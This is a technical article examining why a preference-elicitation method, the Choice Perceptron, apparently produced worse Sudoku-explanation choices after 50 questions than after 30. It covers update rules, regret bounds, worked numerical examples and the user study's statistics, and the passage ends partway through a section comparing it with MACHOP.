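# Overfitting in preference elicitation: why asking a user more questions can make a learned preference model worse

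## How a system learns preferences from comparisons, and what overfitting means here

Preference elicitation means learning what a person wants by asking questions. Programs that plan routes, configure computers or recommend products rely on it because few people can say how many extra litres of fuel they would burn to save an hour of driving, but most can choose between two routes. The system uses a series of these choices to estimate a utility function, which scores options by how much the person wants them. It then searches for the option with the highest score.

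*Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (Foschini, Defresne et al., 2025) reports a case in which asking more questions apparently led to worse choices, although more answers usually improve them. Thirty people compared explanations of Sudoku moves. They liked the explanations that a standard method, the Choice Perceptron, chose after 50 questions less than those it chose after 30. The paper says the method "appears to overfit".

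This is odd, because an extra answer should at worst be harmless. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) treats elicitation as a series of decisions in which every question takes effort and time, but the answer itself does no harm. A system that reasons ideally from correct assumptions about the person can always disregard an answer, so on average one more answer cannot lead it to a worse choice. It may still choose worse for a particular person who answers by mistake. But a late decline, meaning a fall in the quality of the chosen options after an earlier rise, should not appear across many people unless the system reasons imperfectly, its assumptions are wrong, or the measurement is misleading.

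### The elicitation loop

*Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (Defresne, Mandi and Guns, 2025) describes the process as a two-step loop. The system selects a query, usually a pair of options, and asks the person which one they prefer. It then updates its estimate of the utility function based on the answer. If the person says they have no preference, the estimate stays the same.

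After a set number of rounds, the system stops asking questions and chooses an option. It could score every item in a small catalogue, but routing and puzzle explanation have far too many possibilities to list. For these, it uses a solver, a program that searches for the best solution under given constraints, to construct the option with the best learned score. The person may well never have seen that option.

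To learn preferences, the system needs each option described by features, which are numbers that each capture one aspect of the option. Foschini and colleagues describe a Sudoku explanation by twelve features, all of them counts. These cover how many digits already on the grid the explanation uses (called facts), how many row, column and block rules it uses (called constraints), and how close each of these is to the cell in question. The notation φ(y) stands for the list of feature values of an option y.

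A linear utility function gives each feature a weight and adds up the results:

f_w(y) = w·φ(y) = w₁φ₁(y) + w₂φ₂(y) + … 

The learned weights are the system's estimate of the person's true weights, which it never observes. In Sudoku, the features count things that make an explanation longer, so f_w is a cost, where lower is better, and the utility u(y) is the negative of that cost.

Foschini and colleagues give two explanations for the same cell that show why the weights matter. Explanation A uses 8 facts and 1 constraint, while explanation B uses 4 facts and 3 constraints. B is smaller, yet they judge A easier to understand. Suppose these are the only two features, and a person's true weights are 0.5 per fact and 2 per constraint. A's weighted total is 4 + 2 = 6 and B's is 2 + 6 = 8. Lower is better, so A is better for this person. If both weights were 1, the totals would be 9 and 7, and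 B would rank higher.

People do not answer with perfect consistency, and a learner needs some model of how they err. The most common one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of choosing a over b depends on the gap in utility:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(a) − u(b))))

A gap of zero gives a probability of 0.5. The gap of 2 between A and B gives 0.88, so the person would pick B about one time in eight, and a gap of 5 gives 0.99. Under this model, most errors occur when the gap is small. This may underestimate how often people make careless mistakes. Foschini and colleagues also gave their simulated users a flat 10 per cent chance of a wrong answer, because real users make mistakes however far apart the options are.

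Defresne and colleagues learn the weights by maximum likelihood, choosing those that make the answers so far most probable under the model. If y₊ is the option the person chose and y₋ the one they passed over, each answer adds a penalty of −log P(y₊ preferred to y₋), and the procedure minimizes the total penalty. The Choice Perceptron uses a simpler correction after each answer.

### Fit, accuracy and regret

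The argument about overfitting depends on distinguishing three measures of how well the system has learned. Fit is how well the learned utility function reproduces the answers already given. Predictive accuracy is the share of comparisons not used in learning that the function predicts correctly. Regret is the difference in true utility between the best available option and the chosen one.

We can add an invented third explanation, C, with 1 fact and 4 constraints, to the two above. The person has answered only one question, choosing A over B. In this example, the system has learned weights of 5 per fact and 11 per constraint.

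| Explanation | Facts | Constraints | True cost (weights 0.5 and 2) | Learned cost (weights 5 and 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 6 | 51 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 8 | 53 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 8.5 | 49 |

The learned function fits the person's answer perfectly. It puts A ahead of B by a gap of 2, so it gives that answer the same probability, 0.88, as the true function does. But it rates C best, and C is the worst of the three. The regret is 8.5 − 6 = 2.5, or 42 per cent of the lowest cost (Foschini and colleagues report regret in this relative form). Accuracy on the two comparisons the system has not asked about is zero, because the learned function puts C ahead of both A and B.

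A test on fresh comparisons would have exposed the problem in this example, but it may not in others. A learned function could rank a hundred options perfectly except for placing the worst one at the top. It would get only 99 of the 4,950 possible pairs wrong, an accuracy of 98 per cent, and still choose the worst option. Conversely, a function that puts the best option first and the other ninety-nine in exactly the wrong order has an accuracy of 2 per cent but no regret. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, make the practical point that very partial knowledge of someone's utility function is often enough for an optimal decision, so the effect on the decision should guide which questions to ask.

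Research on language models has examined the gap between accuracy and regret more closely. There the learned function is a reward model, which is trained on human comparisons to score a language model's responses. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) study systems that draw several candidate responses and return the one with the highest learned score. They show that a low error rate on pairs does not guarantee a small loss in true reward. If the number of candidates is well chosen, it does support a weaker guarantee about how often the returned response beats a randomly drawn one. The number matters because a larger draw is more likely to include an overrated candidate. In the example of the hundred options, the overrated one has a one in twenty chance of being among five drawn at random, and is always included when all hundred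 are drawn.

In practice, a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the choices made with it are partly correlated. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, and treated each in turn as the true one. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the result was 0.75 when the system picked the best of several responses, and 0.61 when it trained a language model by reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, though 0.75 seems stronger than that. They also found that reward models of similar accuracy could lead to quite different regret. Some researchers therefore test the system's choices separately from its accuracy. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), the learned function selects one of eight responses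 to a prompt, and two other reward models grade the selection.

Researchers can calculate regret only for simulated users, whose true weights they set themselves. A real person's true weights are unknown, so researchers show the person the chosen options and ask how good they are. This measure is called alignment. The Sudoku study measured alignment, so its finding at 50 questions is about the explanations chosen. Alignment can fall even while the model's fit is still improving.

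### Overfitting when the learner picks its own data

The *Generalization* chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning defines overfitting as fitting the training data more closely than the underlying distribution. According to the *Supervised Machine Learning* chapter of another textbook, Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents, a learner usually overfits by finding signal in randomness or by becoming overconfident in its model. In the standard setting, the data set is fixed and the model has more freedom than the data can constrain, so it fits the training data very well but performs poorly on new cases.

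The table above is a small example of this, with two weights and only one answer to constrain them. More data fixes the problem. If the system asks the person to choose between A and C, and they choose A, weights of 5 and 11 no longer reproduce the answers, and every pair that does reproduce them will choose A.

The Sudoku result is the opposite of what the textbook account predicts. The model had the same twelve weights throughout while the number of answers grew, so the risk of overfitting should have been greatest at the start and then fallen. If "overfit" is the right word for what happened between 30 and 50 questions, it has to include a problem that gets worse as answers accumulate.

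The textbook account also assumes that training and test data come independently from the same distribution. Elicitation breaks that assumption because the system uses its current estimate to choose which pairs the person sees, then uses the answers to update the estimate. Active learning is the general term for methods in which the learner selects its own examples. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) explains that the training data then no longer follow the population the learner is supposed to learn about. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) calls this selection effect statistical bias and separates it from overfitting bias, which comes from evaluating a model on its own training data. Either can occur without the other. The 2021 paper also finds that selection can help flexible models that have little data.

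How far the selection skews the data depends on whether the system uses each question to exploit or to explore. A system exploits when it shows the options its current model rates best, and explores when it shows options to learn where that model may be wrong. One reason to exploit is that a user who keeps seeing poor suggestions may lose interest. For this reason, Dragone, Teso and Passerini, who introduced the Choice Perceptron, measure regret at every round by the best option shown (*Constructive Preference Elicitation over Hybrid Combinatorial Spaces*, 2017). They recommend exploring early and exploiting once the estimate is good.

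Exploitation does reveal options that the model overrates. In the Sudoku example, the system would show the person C, the option it currently rates highest, and the person would probably reject it. But exploitation doesn't reveal options that the model underrates, because the system has no reason to show them.

Several things could turn additional answers into worse choices, and more than one may have been at work in the same study:

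- When the system keeps showing near-copies of its favourite, the answers approach coin tosses, and each adjustment of the weights then adds noise.
- An update rule that moves the weights as far after the fiftieth answer as after the first never settles, so late slips can undo earlier learning.
- Under misspecification, where no setting of the weights matches the person, a better match on the narrow range of options under discussion can mean a worse one elsewhere.
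- The person may tire or change their mind, while the model assumes that their preferences stay fixed.
- The solver may seek out options whose learned score flatters them, which in work on reward models goes by the name of overoptimisation.
- With thirty participants whose individual results varied widely, the decline may be partly or wholly chance.

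## How the Choice Perceptron picks its questions and updates its weights

Dragone and colleagues designed the Choice Perceptron for problems in which a solver has to construct the options, such as custom-built computers and travel itineraries. Each query offers the person two or more options. The method keeps a single estimate of the weights and doesn't track how certain each weight is, so it doesn't distinguish a weight informed by thirty answers from one informed by none.

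### The query and the update

In the version that Foschini and colleagues used for Sudoku, each query is a pair and the features are costs. The first option, y₁, is the one with the lowest learned cost. The second balances a low cost against distance from the first:

y₂ = the option that minimizes (1 − γ)·f_w(y) − γ·‖φ(y₁) − φ(y)‖₁

The term in double bars is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the two options' features. The solver cannot return an option with exactly the same features as y₁.

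The number γ sets the balance between distance and cost, and equals 1/t in round t. Only distance counts in round 1, but the cost has nine times the weight of the distance in round 10 and 49 times in round 50. The system therefore moves from exploration to exploitation on a fixed schedule, whether or not its estimate has become accurate. Foschini and colleagues note that after a few rounds the second option is often the second-best one under the current weights.

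Once the person has answered, the weights change by

w ← w + η·(φ(rejected) − φ(chosen))

where η is the step size, or learning rate. If the rejected option has more of some feature than the chosen one, that feature becomes more costly. With more than two options on show, Dragone and colleagues compare the chosen one with the average of the rest.

### A worked example

This example uses three new options with two features each, both costs: A = (3, 1), B = (1, 2) and C = (6, 0). The person's true weights are (1, 4), so the true costs are 7 for A, 9 for B and 6 for C, which makes C the best option. The system starts from weights of (1, 1) with a step size of 0.1.

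| Stage | Weights | Learned cost of A | Learned cost of B | Learned cost of C | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 6 | B |
| Query 1: C chosen over B | (0.5, 1.2) | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.0 | A |
| Query 2: C chosen over A | (0.2, 1.3) | 1.9 | 2.8 | 1.2 | C |
| Round 10: A chosen over C by mistake | (0.5, 1.2) | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.0 | A |
| Same mistake with a step size of 0.02 | (0.26, 1.28) | 2.06 | 2.82 | 1.56 | C |

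In round 1, the system shows B, its current best option, beside C, the option farthest from B. The person picks C. The difference between the rejected and the chosen option is (1, 2) − (6, 0) = (−5, 2), and adding a tenth of it changes the weights to (0.5, 1.2). A now has the lowest learned cost. In round 2, γ is 0.5, and the system shows A beside C because C is farther from A than B is. The person picks C again, and after this second answer the system recommends the right option.

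If the weights stay at (0.2, 1.3), the timetable alone changes which second option the system shows. In round 10, the first option is C. For the second, A scores 0.9 × 1.9 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.31 and B scores 0.9 × 2.8 − 0.1 × 7 = 1.82. The lower score wins, so the system shows A, the runner-up. With the same weights, it would have shown B in rounds 3 and 4, and A from round 5 onwards.

The choice between C and A is harder than the choice between C and B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person with these true weights would pick B over C about one time in twenty, but A over C about one time in four. Picking A over C once returns the weights to (0.5, 1.2), and the person gets A if elicitation stops there. If it continues for one more round and the person picks C over A, C becomes the recommendation again.

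### How far one answer should move the weights

In the example, the system still picks C after one wrong answer if the step size is below 0.07. With a step size of 0.02, it would still pick C after three wrong answers in a row, but not after four. But if the step size were 0.02 from the start, the system would need seven correct answers to reach C, rather than the two it needed with 0.1.

The step size also affects which questions the system asks. Larger steps produce larger weights, which make differences in cost count for more relative to differences in distance. If the weights in round 3 were ten times as large, in the same ratio, A would already be the second option. A large step size therefore makes exploitation start earlier.

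The rule also takes a full step even when the answer agrees with the current model. Suppose that in round 10 the person correctly picks C over A. The system already ranked C first, but the weights still move from (0.2, 1.3) to (−0.1, 1.4), so the first feature now counts as an advantage. Foschini and colleagues define their cost function with positive weights, but nothing in the update formula keeps them positive. The correct answers had already moved the weights too far at (0.2, 1.3). The person would accept 4 units of the first feature to avoid one unit of the second, while the learned weights imply 6.5. Given a choice between A and a new option D = (8, 0), the system would recommend D, although D's true cost is 8 and A's is 7. Exploitation would probably expose this error, as it does with other overrated options.

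Defresne and colleagues compared this rule with two alternatives. One, from the older structured perceptron, takes a full step only if the current model predicted the wrong choice. The other follows from maximum likelihood and multiplies the step by the probability the model gave to the rejected option, so a surprising answer moves the weights more than an expected one. In round 10 of the example, this factor is 0.67 for the mistaken answer and 0.33 for the correct one. The mistaken answer therefore produces a step of 0.067, and C narrowly keeps its place.

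They tested each rule on simulated users over 100 queries, on computer configuration and a routing problem with ten stops. They also tried a batch version of the likelihood rule, which in every round refits the weights to all the answers so far. The figures below are for queries picked using the Choice Perceptron's method.

| Update rule | Configuration: final regret | Configuration: queries to reach 10% regret | Routing: final regret | Routing: queries to reach 10% regret |
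|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full step after every answer (Choice Perceptron) | 6.6% | 51 | 2.7% | 66 |
| Full step after wrong predictions only | 14.6% | Not reached | 12.1% | Not reached |
| Likelihood, one answer at a time | 8.2% | 90 | 1.7% | 39 |
| Likelihood, refitted to all answers | 8.6% | 47 | 1.4% | 25 |

Updating the weights after every answer, as the Choice Perceptron does, is not obviously a defect. Its rule has the lowest final regret on configuration, although the likelihood rules do better on routing, and updating only after wrong predictions is much worse on both tasks. In a related setting, *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (2014) found that the classic perceptron did best on noisy data, while *passive-aggressive* algorithms, which change the weights as much as needed to correct the latest error, did poorly.

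The published versions also set η differently. From the third round on, Dragone and colleagues retuned it by cross-validation on the answers collected so far, choosing among seven values between 0.1 and 10. Cross-validation holds back some of the answers and checks how well weights learned from the others predict them. Defresne and colleagues left out this retuning because it is slow and would have made the comparison less equal. Foschini and colleagues chose a fixed value beforehand in trials on simulated users. A system with a fixed value cannot adjust if a participant answers much less consistently than the simulated users did.

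### What the regret theorem covers

Dragone and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret for a fixed step size. It requires the person to be "reasonable", meaning that they are at least as likely to pick the better of two options as the worse one. Anyone who answers according to the Bradley-Terry model meets this condition. After T rounds,

expected average regret ≤ √(2β/η + 4R²)·‖w*‖ / (α√T) + 2R‖w*‖M / T

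Here w* is the vector of true weights, ‖w*‖ is its length, and R is the maximum length of any option's feature vector.

The proof compares how fast the learned weights lengthen with how fast their overlap (inner product) with the true weights grows. Each answer changes the overlap by η times the gain, which is the true utility of the chosen option minus that of the rejected one. A reasonable person's gain is never negative on average, so the overlap grows, and it grows faster when the options shown carry more regret. The length of the learned weights grows at most in proportion to √T. Since the overlap cannot exceed the product of the two weight vectors' lengths, total regret can grow no faster than √T, and average regret shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T.

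The constant α measures how informative the queries are. It is the lowest ratio, over all informative rounds, of the expected gain to the regret of the worst option shown. For the pair B and C in the example, the expected gain is 2.72 and B's regret is 3, so the ratio is 0.91. For A and C the ratio is 0.46. Exploitation can make α much lower. If the system keeps favouring a mediocre option and shows two near-copies of it with true costs of 9 and 9.1, the person's choice is nearly random and the ratio is about 0.002. Because α is in the denominator of the bound, one such round makes the bound very large.

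The constant β bounds how much the person's choices confirm the current model, on average over the rounds. A choice confirms the model when the learned utility function rates the chosen option above the rejected one. In query 1, the person picked an option with a learned cost of 6 over one with a learned cost of 3, which contradicts the model by 3 and provides a lot of information. Exploitation helps keep β small because two options near the top of the learned ranking have similar scores, so neither choice can confirm the model by much. Dragone and colleagues designed the query rule with this trade-off in mind, because a large distance between the options tends to raise α and similar learned scores keep β near zero.

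M counts the rounds in which the expected gain is zero. If a fifth of all rounds were like this, the second term of the bound would stay at a fifth of the largest regret possible under the theorem's assumptions, however long the elicitation went on. Dragone and colleagues argue that M is close to zero, because under their query rule such a round should occur only when the learned weights point almost directly away from the true ones. This seems too optimistic, because two options that the person values equally also yield no gain, wherever the weights point, and a system that looks for closely matched options is likely to find such pairs.

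The proof adapts an argument from coactive learning, where the person improves the system's suggestion instead of choosing from a set. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2015), in *Coactive Learning*, prove a similar bound without β. In their setting the system shows only its highest-scoring option, so the person's replacement can never have a higher learned score. They also show that no algorithm for coactive learning can improve on the 1/√T rate in general. Their counterexample is a sequence of rounds that each depend on a feature absent from earlier rounds, so past answers don't help.

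The bound is too loose to be of much use at the scale of a user study. In the worked example, R is 6 and ‖w*‖ is about 4.1. Even with β and M at zero and α at 0.46, the bound after 50 questions is about 15, although the worst possible regret in the example is 3. The bound would fall below 3 only after nearly 1,300 questions.

Even a tighter bound would not rule out a late decline, because the theorem bounds only the average regret over all rounds. Suppose regret averages 2 over the first 30 rounds and has fallen to 0.5 by round 30. If it then doubles to 1 and stays there for 20 rounds, the average still falls to 1.6. The bound also counts only the best option shown in each round, so a good second option keeps regret low even when the option the system ranks highest is poor. The final recommendation depends only on the highest-ranked option. The theorem also assumes a fixed linear utility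 function, and it gives no guarantee about the last set of weights, which Foschini and colleagues used to generate the explanations that participants judged.

### Constant steps and last estimates

Theory about the last estimate comes mostly from stochastic gradient descent, a general method that moves parameters a little at a time on the basis of noisy samples. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) works through a simple case with one parameter x, whose best value is 0:

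x ← (1 − ηd)·x − η·noise

The constant d measures how strongly each step pulls x towards 0. This pull shrinks old errors, but each step also adds noise, so with a constant η the parameter ends up fluctuating around the best value. With d = 1 and noise of standard deviation 1, a step size of 0.1 reduces the starting error to 0.5 per cent after 50 steps but leaves fluctuations of about 0.23. A step size of 0.02 eventually reduces the fluctuations to about 0.10, but 36 per cent of the starting error remains after 50 steps. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026) derives a bound with the same two parts for a broad class of problems: one part shrinks over the rounds, and the other is proportional to the step size and does not.

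With this kind of noise, individual estimates go up and down, but their average quality across thirty people should level off. A fall between 30 and 50 questions would need another cause.

More questions may make the Choice Perceptron's model worse because its updates do not always move the weights in the right direction. Its final weights are the starting weights plus η times the sum of all the feature differences between chosen and rejected options. While the person answers consistently, this sum keeps growing in the right direction, so a mistake of fixed size matters less and less. If later queries are close to coin tosses, the useful part of the sum stops growing while the noise continues to build up. Twenty coin tosses that each move a weight by 0.1 up or down will typically displace it by about 0.45, which is more than twice the first weight in the worked example after query 2. The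 person may hardly care which of two near-equal options they get in those rounds, but the same weights decide the next puzzle, where the options can differ widely in value. The size of the effect depends on how much the features of the near-equal options differ, since two options with almost identical features produce only a tiny step.

One remedy is to shrink the steps over time, as Shivaswamy and Joachims do in a variant of their algorithm. Its step size is 1/√t, so the fiftieth answer moves the weights about a seventh as far as the first. The variant also moves the weights back into a bounded region whenever an update takes them outside it. The drawback is that later answers do less to correct the estimate if early answers were misleading or the person's preferences change.

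Another remedy is to base the recommendation on the average of the estimates from many rounds. If the weights in the example stay at (0.2, 1.3) from round 3 until the mistake in round 10, the average of all eleven estimates is about (0.33, 1.25). This average still recommends C, while the last estimate recommends A. But averaging is slower at the start. After two answers, the average of the three estimates recommends A, while the last estimate already recommends C.

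Averaging the estimates helps gradient methods, but only to a limited extent. *New Bounds for the Last Iterate of the Stochastic subGradient Method* (2026) constructs one-parameter problems in which the last estimate is worse than the average by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. That logarithm is about 4 at 50 rounds. Averaging only the last few estimates does not remove the factor, because the average has to cover a constant fraction of all the estimates, as *Tight Analyses for Non-Smooth Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) proves. With a constant step size, averaging also leaves a systematic error, which *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent and Markov Chains* (2017) separates from the random error.

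These results apply to the Choice Perceptron only by analogy, because they concern minimizing a fixed function, whereas the Choice Perceptron's weights determine its next query. *Stable Coactive Learning via Perturbation* (2013), which studies a more closely related setting, reports that coactive learning algorithms can become unstable when feedback is noisy and biased. Neither Dragone and colleagues nor Foschini and colleagues compare the final weights with an average, so it remains open whether averaging would have prevented the decline in the Sudoku study.

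### The original simulations

Dragone and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, with twenty simulated users whose true weights came from a uniform distribution and twenty whose weights came from a normal distribution. The users chose according to the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to sets of more than two options.

The first task had 256 possible products and ran for at most 25 rounds. With two options per query, the Choice Perceptron had lower regret than SetMargin, an earlier method for constructing options. It had higher regret than one of two Bayesian methods, which needed far more computing time. With four options per query, the Choice Perceptron took about as many rounds as SetMargin to converge but ran much faster.

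The second task, computer configuration, had thousands of possible products, too many for the Bayesian methods. When users' weights were drawn from a uniform distribution, the Choice Perceptron beat SetMargin throughout. When the weights were drawn from a normal distribution and users chose between two options, SetMargin caught up after about 80 rounds. Offering three options instead of two improved the Choice Perceptron's results but worsened SetMargin's.

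The third task was planning a trip among ten cities, with 127 features and a new requirement in every round about which cities the trip had to include. Only the Choice Perceptron ran on this task, for 100 rounds, and the measure was average regret. Three options per query gave clearly lower regret than two. Four options did better than three for about 40 rounds, and then the results "worsen considerably".

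Dragone and colleagues had reason to expect the opposite. Larger sets give the person more chances to pick something good, and averaging over the rejected options makes each update more cautious. They tentatively attribute the result to the 20-second limit they set for the solver. Choosing four options at once from so large a space is hard, and a solver that runs out of time may return a poor set. But they report, without showing the data, that raising the limit to 60 seconds did not improve the results. This makes the time limit a less likely cause but doesn't rule it out, since the problem may have needed much more than a minute.

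This is a precedent for the Sudoku result, and in one way a stronger sign of trouble, because average regret changes slowly and can rise only if regret in the current rounds is higher than the average of all earlier rounds. The simulated users had fixed preferences that were exactly linear in the features, and they never got tired, so fatigue, changing tastes and misspecification cannot explain the rise after round 40. The remaining possible causes are noisy answers, the choice of queries, the repeated retuning of the step size and the solver itself, and the published results do not separate them.

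## The user study in which alignment fell between 30 and 50 questions

Foschini and colleagues posted their study in November 2025 and published it in the AAAI 2026 proceedings. They wanted a program to explain the solution of a logic puzzle one step at a time. In Sudoku, each step fills in one cell and highlights the digits and rules that force the answer. A cell usually has several valid explanations. Programs commonly show the one that uses the fewest facts and constraints in total, but people may find a longer explanation easier if it relies on familiar rules. The researchers tried to learn which explanations each person finds easy.

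The user study compared the Choice Perceptron with a new variant called MACHOP. MACHOP chooses the second option in each question to differ from the first on features that seem important or that few earlier questions have tested.

### What the participants did

Both methods used the same twelve features to describe explanations. Six count row, column and block constraints, with separate counts for those that contain the explained cell (adjacent) and those that don't (distant). Three count facts: adjacent ones, distant ones with the same digit as the explained cell, and distant ones with other digits. The last three count the adjacent facts again, according to whether they share a row, column or block with the cell. Explanation B from the earlier example has 2 adjacent facts, 2 distant facts with the same digit, 1 adjacent row constraint and 2 distant block constraints.

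Thirty people answered up to 50 questions for each method. After 10, 30 and 50 answers, Foschini and colleagues tested the weights learned so far on a new puzzle, which takes 56 steps to solve using the smallest explanations. At each step, the participant saw the smallest explanation and the one with the lowest learned cost, and either picked one or said they had no preference. The table gives the average percentage of steps on which participants gave each response.

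| Answers so far | Choice Perceptron preferred | Smallest preferred | No preference | MACHOP preferred | Smallest preferred | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.2 | 63.3 | 20.5 | 25.2 | 52.2 | 22.6 |
| 30 | 44.8 | 33.2 | 22.1 | 70.7 | 10.8 | 18.5 |
| 50 | 38.8 | 42.5 | 18.7 | 72.6 | 13.2 | 14.3 |

Between 30 and 50 answers, the Choice Perceptron's share fell by 6.0 percentage points, or about three of the 56 steps. It had beaten the smallest explanations at 30 answers but narrowly lost to them at 50. MACHOP's share hardly changed. Foschini and colleagues write that the Choice Perceptron "appears to overfit, likely due to excessive exploitation".

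Both methods had poor results after 10 answers. Foschini and colleagues mention equal weights as a possible starting point. With equal weights on the raw counts, the learned function would nearly match the rule of picking the smallest explanation, except that it would count adjacent facts more than once. If the study started this way, people should have been roughly evenly split before the first question. In that case, the first 10 answers made both methods worse, and the Choice Perceptron's results fell, rose and fell again. This could be different if the features were rescaled, because equal weights would then not favour the smallest explanation in the same way.

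The average also hides large differences between people. These are the Choice Perceptron's shares across the 30 participants:

| Percentage of steps preferred | After 30 answers | After 50 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest participant | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Lower quartile | 32.6 | 16.5 |
| Median | 47.3 | 44.6 |
| Upper quartile | 56.7 | 58.5 |
| Highest participant | 85.7 | 91.1 |

The median fell by only one and a half steps out of 56, while the lower quartile fell by nine. The upper quartile and the maximum rose slightly. So the method seems to have given a minority of participants much worse explanations after 50 questions than after 30, and done about as well as before for the rest. But the people in the bottom quarter at 50 may not be those who were there at 30, and without individual results we can't tell how many people's scores fell.

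### Could the fall be chance?

Foschini and colleagues found that MACHOP clearly did better than the Choice Perceptron. A one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between each person's two scores, gives p-values below 0.001 after 10 answers and below 0.000001 after 30 and 50. After 30 and 50 answers, no participant chose the Choice Perceptron's explanations more often than MACHOP's. They also report Cliff's delta, the chance that a randomly picked MACHOP score is higher than a randomly picked Choice Perceptron score, minus the chance that it is lower. It rises from 0.37 after 10 answers to 0.62 after 30 and 0.71 after 50.

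None of these tests compares 30 answers with 50 for the same method, but the published averages and standard deviations allow a rough check. The standard error of the Choice Perceptron's average is about 3.9 points after 30 answers and about 4.7 after 50 (the standard deviation of 25.7 divided by the square root of 30). If the two averages came from different people, the standard error of the difference would be 6.1 points, and chance could easily produce a fall of 6.0.

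The same people took both tests, however, so a better analysis would compare each person with themselves. How much this helps depends on the correlation between people's scores after 30 answers and after 50, which Foschini and colleagues do not report. The table below shows how high that correlation would have to be for each change to be significant at the 5 per cent level in a paired t-test.

| Measure (percentage points) | After 30 answers | After 50 answers | Change | Correlation needed |
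|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice Perceptron preferred | 44.8 | 38.8 | −6.0 | 0.78 |
| Smallest explanation preferred | 33.2 | 42.5 | +9.3 | 0.36 |
| Choice Perceptron's lead | 11.6 | −3.7 | −15.3 | 0.57 |

The growing preference for the smallest explanations is stronger evidence of a decline than the 6-point fall. Fewer people said they had no preference after 50 answers than after 30, which partly offset the Choice Perceptron's losses. A correlation of 0.5 or 0.6 between scores on the two tests seems plausible, because the person and the puzzle were the same and the weights after 50 answers built on those after 30. But the scores were more spread out on the second test, which suggests that some people's results changed a lot.

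A real decline therefore seems more likely than not, but the evidence is borderline. It is also weaker than it looks in the table, because the study was designed to compare two methods and the fall was noticed only after the results were in. Choosing the most favourable of three measures at that point makes a chance result look more convincing. The standard errors also cover differences between people but not between puzzles, so the result might have been different with a second test puzzle.

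### Tiredness and familiarity

Each participant labelled about 400 pairs in 45 to 90 minutes, an average of 7 to 14 seconds per pair, including time spent waiting for the program. The design implies up to 100 pairs for learning and 336 for testing (2 methods × 3 tests × 56 steps), so more than three-quarters of the pairs were for testing. By the last test, participants may well have been tired or bored.

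Careless answers in the tests cannot explain the decline if they affected both methods equally. Excluding the steps where people had no preference, they chose MACHOP's explanations 87 per cent of the time after 30 answers and 85 per cent after 50, while the Choice Perceptron's share fell from 57 to 48 per cent. Random clicking pushes both shares towards 50 per cent, so it would lower MACHOP's higher share more. Random clicking on 6 per cent of the steps would account for MACHOP's whole drop but would lower the Choice Perceptron's share by less than half a point.

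A gradual shift in taste is harder to rule out. The study seems to have used the same test puzzle throughout, in which case participants saw the same 56 smallest explanations up to six times. They may have learned to read them more quickly and come to like them more. This would lower the Choice Perceptron's percentage more than MACHOP's, because participants were closer to evenly split on the Choice Perceptron's explanations. The odds of choosing MACHOP over the smallest explanation fell by 16 per cent between the last two tests. The same fall in the odds would take the Choice Perceptron's percentage from 57 to 53, a little under half of its actual decline. The shift in taste could have been larger if MACHOP's model was still improving, because the improvement would have hidden part of the shift.

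Tired people could also have given worse answers to the learning questions, which would have made the learned weights less accurate. MACHOP's stability is evidence against this only if participants were equally tired when they used each method. Foschini and colleagues do not say which method came first, whether they varied the order, or whether they mixed the methods' questions together. If everyone had used MACHOP first, we could infer little from its good results about how people answered an hour later.

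Other studies have taken more care over this. In *CRED* (2026), 25 people compared pairs of robot movements under three methods for choosing questions. The researchers randomized the order of the methods for each task, asked each person only 6 questions per task, and left out a fourth method to avoid tiring people.

The Sudoku study would have left much less doubt if the program had saved the weights after 10, 30 and 50 answers and tested all three sets at the end, in random order. Any tiredness or familiarity with the puzzle would then have affected all three equally, so the test would have shown whether the later weights really produced worse explanations. Fatigue could still have affected the answers the program learned from.

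### Whether the model overfitted

A study shows overfitting only if a model does worse on new cases while fitting its training data at least as well as before. The Sudoku tests provide some evidence about new cases. At each step, the learned explanation is the one the model rates best, so the model always predicts that the person will like it at least as much as the smallest explanation. Whenever the person preferred the smallest one, the model was wrong, unless it had rated the two equally. With the Choice Perceptron, people preferred the smallest explanation on 33 per cent of steps after 30 answers and 43 per cent after 50. These comparisons are unusually hard because the solver tends to find explanations that the model overrates, so errors on ordinary pairs may have been rarer.

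Foschini and colleagues do not report how well the weights reproduced the answers people had already given, so we can't say whether the model overfitted. The Choice Perceptron makes one correction per answer and never goes back to earlier answers, so its fit to them can easily get worse as it learns.

The worked example in the previous section shows how this can happen. By round 10, the person had chosen C over B, C over A and then, by mistake, A over C. The weights before the mistake agree with two of these three answers, while the updated weights agree only with the mistaken one. Both the recommendation and the fit to the answers got worse, which means the model had lost what it had learned from earlier answers rather than overfitted.

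The two possibilities call for different remedies. If the weights after 50 answers fitted all the answers well but misrepresented the preferences behind them, the questions covered too little or the features left out something people cared about. Refitting the same function to the same answers would not help much. If the weights no longer fitted the first 30 answers, refitting them to all 50 might have been enough. The participants' recorded answers would be enough to check which happened.

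### What else separates MACHOP from the Choice Perceptron

The main evidence for "excessive exploitation" is the comparison with MACHOP, which explores more and whose alignment did not decline. But both methods reduce the weight on exploration on the same 1/t schedule. Foschini and colleagues instead changed how MACHOP measures the distance between options. MACHOP also differs from the standard method in two other ways that could explain the result.

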